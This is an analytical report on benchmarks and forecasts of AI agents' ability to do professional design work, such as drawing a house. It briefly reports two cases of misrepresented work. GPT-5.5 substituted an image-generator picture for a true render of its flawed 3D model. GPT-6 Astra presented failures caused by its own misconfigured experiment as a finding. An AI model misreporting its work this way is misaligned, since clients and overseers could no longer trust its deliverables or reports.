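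Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not have accepted the work as finished.

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed block without surface materials.

Software normally calculates such a picture, called a render, from the 3D model by working out what a virtual camera placed in the room would see. If the basin blocks the door in the model, it also blocks the door in the render. An image generator isn't constrained this way and can show a shower wider than the wall behind it. A client who approved GPT-5.5's picture could order tiles and fittings for a room that doesn't match the floor plan.

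The surest way to catch the substitution is to open the 3D file and view the room from the same position as in the picture. A client without the software can ask for a second view from the opposite corner and compare both with the plan. This test is weaker because a good image generator might produce two pictures that match each other but not the model.

#### Common faults in rejected work

Agents were already known to produce files that were inconsistent with each other. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written comments from about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents by type of fault, and one piece of work could have several. The comments described houses that changed appearance from one 3D view to the next, and floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches.

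| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | How it might appear in the example house |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Crude elevations that no builder could use |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | No window schedule |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | A floor plan that doesn't open |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A picture with a window that the plan lacks |

An agent can prevent many of the incomplete sets and broken files by opening every file before delivery and comparing the list of files with the brief. Poor quality is harder to prevent, because the agent has to recognize that its own elevation is crude. The shares come from agents that passed at most six projects, so they cannot be used to estimate how often each fault occurs in work from late 2026.

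### An agent that sends work back

Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the Center for AI Safety added a second agent, a critic, to its mid-2026 tests. The first agent produces the files. The critic opens them, takes screenshots, compares them with the brief and lists its objections, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the files, and the cycle repeats until the critic accepts the work or the project's budget runs out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

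On the floor-plan project, the critic might object that the hallway has no width marked and that one furniture layout puts a wardrobe in front of a door. These objections are useful because each points to a specific place and the worker can fix it in one step. A vague objection, such as "the bathroom looks unprofessional", would be harder to act on.

The critic can only send back faults that it notices. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom reached the human judges despite the loop, so either the critic didn't open the 3D model and compare it with the picture, or the worker ran out of budget before it repaired the geometry. A critic built on the same model as the worker is also likely to miss the same faults, like an agent that checks its own cross-references twice.

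The Center for AI Safety found that the loop improved results, but it doesn't report the rates with and without the loop, so the loop's effect can't be separated from that of the newer models. In Gallagher's test, a human architect did the critic's job. The index allows no human help, so it counts a project as a failure even if one comment from an architect would have fixed it.

### Why an automated judge was too generous

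Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. This agent opens the professional's work and the AI's work in real applications, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The developers adjusted a single strictness threshold on four earlier agents until the judge passed about the same share of the agents' work as the human judges had, roughly 3 per cent. They then used it on two models it had not judged before.

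| Model | Projects passed by people | Projects passed by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 (6.3%) | 43 (17.9%) | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 (8.3%) | 45 (18.8%) | 2.3 times |

People had therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge approved. A client who relied on this judge would have received unacceptable work about two times in three.

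The AI judge's close match on the earlier agents was not evidence that it was accurate, because its developers had tuned it to match. As an invented example, suppose it scores work from 0 to 100 and passes anything above 80. An older agent's failures often have missing files or crude shapes, so they might score about 30 and be correctly rejected. A newer agent's failures look finished, so they might score 85 and pass, even though a client would still reject them. The published results fit this pattern. The judge passed about 3 per cent of all the earlier agents' work, but at least 12 per cent of the GPT-5.5 projects that people had rejected.

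The Center for AI Safety attributes the problem to poor software skills. The bathroom looks attractive in the picture, so to reject it, a judge has to open the 3D project in the right program, move around in it and notice that the geometry is malformed. Operating such programs is among the things agents do worst, and the judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades.

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A firm could use a judge like this to test whether a new harness works better than the old one, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether to send a particular set of drawings to a client. The judge also showed less difference between the two new models than people did, who passed a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5.

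#### Who graded the latest result

It therefore matters who judged Fable 5.2's 99 projects. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, runs the human grading for the official results. Anthropic published the 41.3 per cent in its own table of benchmark scores. The table's notes refer to the model's system card (a technical report) for the methods and don't identify who ran the agents or graded their work. The *Remote Labor Index* entry in Epoch AI's catalogue of benchmarks carries the label "Not enough info".

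An over-generous judge is unlikely to have produced the result, given the other scores in the table. Human judges had given Fable 5 a rate of 15.8 per cent, and its successor, Fable 5.1, has a rate of 17.9 per cent in Anthropic's table. If the grading had inflated that score as much as the AI judge did for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Fable 5.1's real rate would be 6 to 8 per cent, about half of Fable 5's. All four rates in Anthropic's table also correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, as they would if someone had graded the full set.

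The result may understate what Fable 5.2 can do, because Fable 5.2 ran at its "high" effort setting, while the other models in the table ran at their highest.

### Epoch's trial on its own staff's work

A freelancer gets a complete brief, but an employee has to know how the organisation likes things done. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models in the employee's situation at Epoch AI, where all three work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

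Hong and colleagues scored the work with a rubric listing the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of them on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

This is partly because failures compound, as they do over a long agent run. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

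| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |

Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard, but the table shows why a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean an agent has done 65 per cent of the job. It also shows how a small improvement in the quality of each part can greatly increase the number of finished projects. This may partly explain why Fable 5.2 passed more than twice as many freelance projects as Fable 5.1.

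A model may also miss the requirements that matter most. For one task, the models had to design a chart after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. Fable 5.1's chart was so crowded that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer's was simple.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An agent could make the same mistake with the example house if it entered the wrong orientation in a daylight simulation, got a result showing a dark kitchen, and advised the client to pay for a skylight. It would still get full marks under a rubric that only checks whether the agent ran a simulation.

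The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. This suggests that an agent working on a house will be more reliable at drawing a layout that an architect has sketched than at deciding what a client needs when the client's description is vague.

Epoch has removed one task from the test because AI now does it well enough. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others, and none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 can therefore satisfy the clients of 99 freelance projects and still fall short of what one employer expects. However, the trial covered only 11 tasks from one research organisation,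 so it is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they would fail elsewhere.

### What other tests leave out

Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests of paid work that gave very different results. GDPval, from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

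| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Typical output | Drawings, 3D models, video, audio | Office documents | Short written answers |
| Origin of the tasks | Real projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them harder for AI |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files provided | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones as well |
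| Who judges | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | An AI, against a rubric |

The choice of test can greatly change the result. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71 per cent of GDPval tasks but on only 2.5 per cent of Remote Labor Index projects. Models at the time were much better at text than at pictures, sound and 3D shapes, and the GDPval tasks were also shorter than the Remote Labor Index projects.

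An architect's practice does all these kinds of work. Replying to a supplier about the price of windows resembles a GDPval task, because everything needed is in the request. Finding the current soil report in a folder that also holds two older versions and another client's files resembles APEX-Agents. Drawing the house resembles the Remote Labor Index. A score from any one of these tests would therefore be a misleading guide to the practice as a whole.

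APEX-Agents relies on an AI judge, but Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable for its tasks. About 90 per cent of them end in a written answer, and the judge only has to check whether that answer contains particular facts, rather than open a 3D model. However, APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for AI models, so they may no longer be typical of the work.

The software available in a test also affects the results. The agents in the Remote Labor Index work on Linux, where Photoshop and Autodesk's Fusion 360 don't run, so they use less capable substitutes. An agent with access to the programs that architects normally use might do better.

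None of the three tests includes a conversation with the client. The agent gets one set of instructions and delivers one set of files. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, and they asked each freelancer for a brief with enough information to complete the work. The eight-room description would not have met that requirement, and an agent would get no credit for asking about the missing hall.

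A test for this kind of commission would have to start with a client's request of a few sentences. Someone would play the client, with a budget and preferences that the agent could discover only by asking, and would comment on two rounds of drafts. An architect would do the same job for comparison. Judges would then choose between the two designs without knowing which was the agent's. They would have enough time to open the building models, and a permit reviewer would check both designs.

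## How far a capable agent is from general intelligence

An agent that passed such a test could turn a client's few sentences into a design for a house the client wants, but designing houses is only one trade. How close the agent would be to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition, because skill at designing houses counts for a lot under one definition in use and for nothing under another.

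### Three definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points for visual processing and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and retain them.

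The models of late 2026 would probably score higher, at least on vision. But a model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90 and still have a serious gap, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a form of amnesia. One of their memory tests is whether a system keeps applying someone's preferences and corrections without a reminder. An architect does this by leaving sliding doors out of the June drawings because the client said in March that they hate them.

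The tests leave out specialised professional skills, so an AI earns no points directly for drawing a house. It could pass without knowing what a window schedule is, as many well-educated adults would. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for its precise reference group but notes that adapting and weighting the tests for AI still involved discretionary choices.

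ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, an agent's existing ability to draw a house matters much less than how much practice it would need to become a cost consultant as well. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, measures part of this ability with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions.

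OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By this definition, an agent's drawings count in full, however it learned to produce them. Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions like this one because a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone does.

It isn't clear how well OpenAI's newest models meet the company's own standard. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, the company's own test. The best published rate on the Remote Labor Index, 41.3 per cent, falls short of "most" even for work with a complete brief.

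An architect needs at least four abilities that an agent doesn't need to draft a set of drawings from someone else's sketch. The table shows how far the tests closest to each definition cover these abilities.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues' tests | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a new trade on the job | Lasting memory for new rules and procedures | Learning the rules of a new game | No |
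| Carrying a project for months | Whether preferences and corrections persist | No | No |
| Working out an unclear goal | Planning and understanding other minds, in questions with set answers | The goal is hidden but fixed | No, because every brief is complete |
| Noticing its own mistakes | Avoiding made-up facts | A wrong guess can show up in the next move | Only indirectly, when a missed mistake fails the project |

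None of the three covers a client who doesn't yet know what they want, which is how many houses begin.

### One system for many trades

In 2023, a leading AI system for room layouts could do nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5, which drew Gallagher's house in 2026, is a general model that can also plan scientific work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

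OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* similarly presents its model as capable across many fields. The model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the company's demonstrations include a circuit board, a car transmission and an American tax form. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, it scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about 75 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

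The gap may be smaller because nobody had to invent a new kind of system for each trade. If one training process produces a drafter, a programmer and a mathematician, more of the same training may be enough to produce a cost consultant. This argument is good for trades with plenty of examples and results that someone can check. It is weaker for an agent that has to learn a trade after its training has ended, as a graduate does in an architect's office.

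### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning of this kind on a small scale. Each game is turn-based and comes with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning and then plan the moves. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

A model's score depends heavily on the harness.

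| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newer model's 100 per cent. The 70.3 per cent is ARC Prize's figure, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the history when it gets long. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted harness with the reasoning setting switched off. It scored 35.2 per cent in the standard harness. The puzzles were the same, so the difference suggests that the model's main difficulty was keeping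 track of what it had already worked out.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game once its harness retained its reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

Both scores are defensible. A person doesn't forget their train of thought between two moves, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning handicaps it, but ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with its own notes. For the example house, working in the adapted harness is like drawing the whole set in one sitting, while working in the standard one is like handing the job to a colleague every evening with a page of notes. A months-long project involves many such handovers, so the standard harness's lower score is probably the better guide to it.

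#### Learning from few moves

In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. This is more surprising than its score, because ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, since a machine might solve a game only by trying far more moves. Astra instead wrote a compact shorthand for the rules and used it to plan. In a separate setup that let it run code, it built small programs for each game, such as a maze solver, which it later extended to handle moving guards.

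Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, although OpenAI used the result to declare the start of the AGI era. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike the work of meeting a client's wishes. A system can also score highly on such puzzles without being general. In the 2026 contest for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning entry scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 the year before, but it is unsuited to designing a house.

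### Uneven ability

An AI's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at a similar one. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, reads construction drawings very accurately but gets about half of the new values wrong when it revises one. A person who could read drawings that well would almost certainly be able to revise them correctly too.

An agent's ability varies across professions. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, yet they call it bad at software engineering. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as the state of the art in that field in September. A firm therefore has to test an agent on the firm's own work, and again when the model changes.

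#### Designing an experiment and choosing a project

Research on AI safety shows one pattern behind the unevenness. Opus 5.5 beat the experts in Sherburn's test, where the problem was fixed and every experiment returned a result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a different part of a researcher's judgement, namely deciding which project is worth doing.

In one study, models saw pairs of research proposals and judged which was better. The correct answers came from experienced researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong, clear preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50 per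 cent expected from guessing.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

That doesn't necessarily mean that Astra's judgement is worse than a coin toss. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 5.2 percentage points

Random guessing would therefore score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times out of 20. Even Fable 5's 60 per cent is at the edge of that range. The lack of progress is more informative than the exact ranking, because models improved greatly at many other tasks over the same months.

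The human standard is also unreliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models also had little chance to reason and no web search. Both the researchers and the models might do better with more time. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent.

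Designing a house involves both kinds of judgement. An agent can move the kitchen windows until a simulation shows 500 lux, which is like designing an experiment because each attempt returns a number. Deciding whether a particular family would be happier with a hall or a bigger living room is like choosing between proposals, because the agent gets no result until the family has lived there for a year.

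### The sceptics' claims a year later

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, October 2025) makes a sceptical case that is specific enough to check, putting the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1 per cent. Its definition of AGI is stricter than the three above. It requires a system to at least equal people in how few examples it needs, how reliably it works, how well it adapts to new problems and how original its ideas are.

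| Claim in October 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models have produced no new scientific insight | GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics |
| They would fail at a video game they had never seen | GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person |
| Agents will not improve rapidly, because there is too little data to train them on | The best rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months |
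| Benchmarks suit language models, and software grades them | People grade the Remote Labor Index, and agents began it near zero |
| Models do poorly at economically valuable work | They now satisfy many freelance clients, but fail on most projects |

The first three claims have not held up. Bouchard explained them by saying that language models mostly memorise, but memory alone can't explain how a model wins a game whose rules it has to discover. The fourth claim was a fair criticism of many tests in 2025, but it doesn't apply to the tests that matter most here.

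The last claim, which Bouchard considered the best test, is still partly true. Reliability is the main problem. Bouchard's example is a task that people get right 99.999 per cent of the time, a rate that an AGI would have to match. Fable 5.2 fails 59 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Hong found that neither it nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Bouchard also argued that AGI needs an approach beyond language models, and that nobody could take one from first idea to finished system in seven years. Steven Byrnes replied that language models had gone from a few obscure papers in 2018 to passing almost every written exam in about that time. Bouchard answered that a lot of progress isn't necessarily enough. Existing models have improved so much without a replacement that, as of 2026, the disagreement matters less, though it isn't settled.

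A more cautious sceptical position fits the evidence better. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but expects it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. Training by trial and error requires scoring the model's attempts, and proofs and computer programs are easy to score. The results on research proposals support Marcus. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against a strict version of the argument. No program can reliably decide whether a client would accept an animation or a 3D model, yet the best rate on the index more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Skill seems to carry over to work that is hard to score, as long as the brief makes clear what the client wants.

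### Remembering a project for months

A building project generates a lot of knowledge that exists nowhere else, such as which window the client changed their mind about and why the engineer moved a beam. A model can't have learned this in training. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) describes how agents effectively start each new task from scratch unless someone adds a memory system.

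*IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such systems work on building models. Suppose the client of the example house says in April that every window on the garden side should have triple glazing, but nobody enters this in the building model. In July the client asks how many square metres of triple glazing to order. The agent has to remember the conversation, find the right windows in the model and add up their areas.

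The benchmark has 143 questions like this, each following an average of 28 earlier conversations about the same project. The researchers tried three kinds of memory system. One stores separate facts and searches them by meaning, another links facts in a graph, and the third keeps a text file that the agent updates after every conversation.

| What the agent has from earlier conversations | Correct answers |
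|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The best memory system, fed with the user's messages and the agent's replies | 32.4% |
| The best memory system, fed with the user's messages only | 54.4% |
| All the user's messages, in full, in the prompt | 83.2% |
| All the user's messages and the agent's replies, in full, in the prompt | 44.1% |

The memory systems usually found the right subject but lost the details. In the second row, the notes the agent retrieved were relevant in 90 per cent of tasks but contained the key facts in only 49 per cent. For the example house, the agent might find a note that the client had discussed triple glazing, with no mention of which windows.

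The last two rows show the risk of giving the model everything. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a large context window to make up for the model's lack of memory. The approach works well here when the prompt contains only what the client wrote, but accuracy falls by almost half when the prompt also includes the agent's own replies, even though the facts are the same.

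Late-2026 agents may do better than these results suggest. The main tests used Grok-4.3. When Du and colleagues switched to Gemini-3.5-Flash, it searched the fact store about five times as often and answered more questions correctly, though still fewer than 60 per cent. The researchers invented the project facts and put all of them in the user's messages, so ignoring the agent's replies looks more useful in these tests than it would be in a real project, where a reply might contain the only record of a calculation.

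Part of the problem is engineering. The text-file system became about as accurate as the best system when the researchers gave it a template that recorded each outside fact separately, with its exact value. The same template slightly lowered the score of the system that already stored separate facts. An architect who uses an agent for a long project could therefore keep a short list of decisions, with the date and exact wording of each, and have the agent read it at the start of every session. The list would help with the triple glazing, but not with a preference that nobody wrote down.

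### Knowledge in firms' private files

The same difficulty exists for the profession as a whole. In a 2024 scan of the future for RIBA, Greaves expected AI systems to soon absorb most of the publicly available material on architecture, but argued that much of the practical knowledge is in firms' own archives of contracts, sketches, letters, office standards, floor plans and digital models. Junior architects learn to interpret this material through education and from mentors at work. Greaves therefore suggested watching for powerful AI systems that can draw on a firm's private data.

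An agent with access to such an archive could copy the firm's standard detail for a garden door instead of inventing one, and check a new room list against what similar houses cost. Marked-up drafts may be the most useful files, because they pair a mistake with its correction. The models in Gallagher's test had a little help of this kind, from one old construction set.

A firm can let the agent search the archive, which requires no training but runs into the problems that Du and colleagues measured. Twenty years of correspondence contains far more irrelevant text than 28 conversations do. Alternatively, a developer can train a model on the files, which would build the firm's habits into it. Many firms would have to contribute their files to provide much data, and they have reasons to refuse, including their clients' privacy and the value of the knowledge to competitors.

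Neither approach would close the whole gap. Files mostly record what a firm decided and seldom why. An archive might show that 38 of a firm's last 40 houses have a hall, but it would not show that the two families without one regretted it if they said so only on the phone. Greaves also lists human-like judgement as a separate milestone from professional knowledge. The research-proposal results support that distinction, because models that have read a vast amount of published research still choose poorly between proposals.

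Access to private files would therefore help most with drafting and checking, where agents are already strongest. For the eight-room house, the agent could learn from the archive that most of the firm's clients want a hall, but it would still have to find out whether this client does.

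## Forecasting when agents will do a given design job

A client who hopes to build in 2028, or an architect deciding whether to hire another drafter, would want to know when an agent could turn a rough description of the example house into a finished set of drawings. Most published forecasts are about programming, AI research or general intelligence. A forecaster can still use them for a design job by following six steps: define the job and what counts as success, choose a measure with a known trend, extend the trend, correct for what the measure misses, state a probability, and score the forecast when the date arrives.

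### Fixing the terms

A prediction such as "AI will design houses by 2028" is too vague to score. One person could say it came true in October 2026, when Opus 5.5 produced a full set of drawings from Gallagher's sketches. Another could deny in 2028 that it had come true, because agents still needed an architect to mark up their drafts. Forecasters could get a result that both would have to accept by using the stand-in client test described earlier and adding a deadline, a price limit and a pass mark.

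| Term | For the example house |
|---|---|
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Agent | Any general-purpose agent on public sale, for up to $500 per house |
| Trials | 20 one-storey houses of about 120 square metres, each for a different client and plot in one city |
| Inputs | A few sentences from the client, a site survey and a soil report; an engineer sizes the structure |
| Human help | A person playing the client answers questions and comments on two drafts; no architect takes part |
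| Acceptance | The client and two of three architects, who don't know who drew it, rate the set at least as good as an architect's; a permit reviewer asks for no more corrections |
| Success rate | At least 16 of the 20 houses |

The line on human help affects the difficulty most. If an architect supplied the sketch and two rounds of redlines, this would be a job Opus 5.5 has already done once.

Sixteen out of 20 is 80 per cent, but luck matters with so few trials. An agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would pass this test about 63 per cent of the time. An agent with a true rate of 70 per cent would pass 24 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 90 per cent would pass 96 per cent of the time.

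The test is also expensive. If an architect needs 120 hours (three working weeks) for each set, the 20 comparison sets will take 2,400 hours. Perhaps nobody will pay for that, so the forecaster should name a substitute in advance, such as the first human-graded score of 80 per cent on the Remote Labor Index.

### Extending METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in agents' abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results, which amounts to:

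chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. For a 120-hour job, that gives:

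log₂(120 / 27) = 2.2 doublings

2.2 × 3.6 months = about 8 months

An agent would therefore reach 50 per cent success on a job of this length in July 2027. The forecast for the example house requires 80 per cent, because a client would be unlikely to hire a drafter who fails half the time.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to the METR figures in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. If the same ratio of 5.5 holds for later models, an agent needs a 50 per cent horizon of about 660 hours before it can do a 120-hour job 80 per cent of the time. Reaching that takes 4.6 doublings, or 17 months, which moves the date to April 2028.

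#### Software tasks and design tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, most of which a program can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do all the work a professional does in an eight-hour day. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer rather than an employee who already knows the project. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when someone judges their work as a whole.

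METR applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, each tenfold shortfall in horizon adds about a year to a forecast.

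OpenAI's data on its own staff's work suggest that a factor of ten is realistic. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. Their 50 per cent horizon for such work is therefore roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours. They also failed on 75 per cent of complex tasks in one kind of programming, so the horizon varies widely even within one company.

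Nobody has measured a horizon for design. The closest task in METR's November update may be one in which models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated some newer models, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is progress, but two verbal grades are not enough to extrapolate a trend.

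#### Uncertain human times

The horizon also depends on how long people take, which is hard to measure for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a task set with 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Changing the tasks also shortened the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the old and new sets of tasks and models largely overlapped.

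ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less stable, because an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the forecast date for the 120-hour job about four months earlier or later.

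Doublings in task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty was close to regular, which is reassuring for the present trend, but few of the tasks were long enough to show whether this continues up to 120 hours.

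The table applies the main corrections to the same 120-hour job, counting from METR's update of 20 November 2026.

| Assumption | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figures, 50% success | 2.2 | 8 | July 2027 |
| Doubling slows to every 7 months, the 2019–2025 average | 2.2 | 15 | February 2028 |
| 80% success | 4.6 | 17 | April 2028 |
| The horizon for design is a tenth of that for software, 50% success | 5.5 | 20 | July 2028 |
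| A tenth of the horizon and 80% success | 7.9 | 29 | April 2029 |

### Extending the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's work with a professional's, is much closer to design. The best rate on it rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 41.3 per cent on 9 November 2026, about twelve and a half months later. A straight line through percentages would eventually pass 100, so forecasters often convert them to log-odds first:

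log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives −3.66 for 2.5 per cent, −0.35 for 41.3 per cent and 1.39 for 80 per cent. The log-odds rose by 3.31 in 12.5 months, or 0.265 a month, and have another 1.74 to go:

1.74 / 0.265 = 6.6 months

The best agent would therefore complete 80 per cent of the projects at the end of May 2027. However, this date depends on choices that two data points can't settle.

| Change to the calculation | Date for 80% |
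|---|---|
| None | End of May 2027 |
| Start at 5%, as if the first agents had had the longer time limits and better software of 2026 | July 2027 |
| Assume that 15% of the projects stay out of reach | September 2027 |
| Leave out Fable 5.2 and end with Opus 5.5, at 21.3% on its release in September | October 2027 |
| Draw the line through the percentages instead of the log-odds | November 2027 |

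The 5 and 15 per cent are invented, but the test conditions did improve, and the agents still lack some professional software. The fourth row shows that Fable 5.2 alone brings the date forward by four months.

All five dates fall in 2027, but they depend on the rise continuing at roughly its recent pace. They are also for projects with a complete brief, which the example house lacks.

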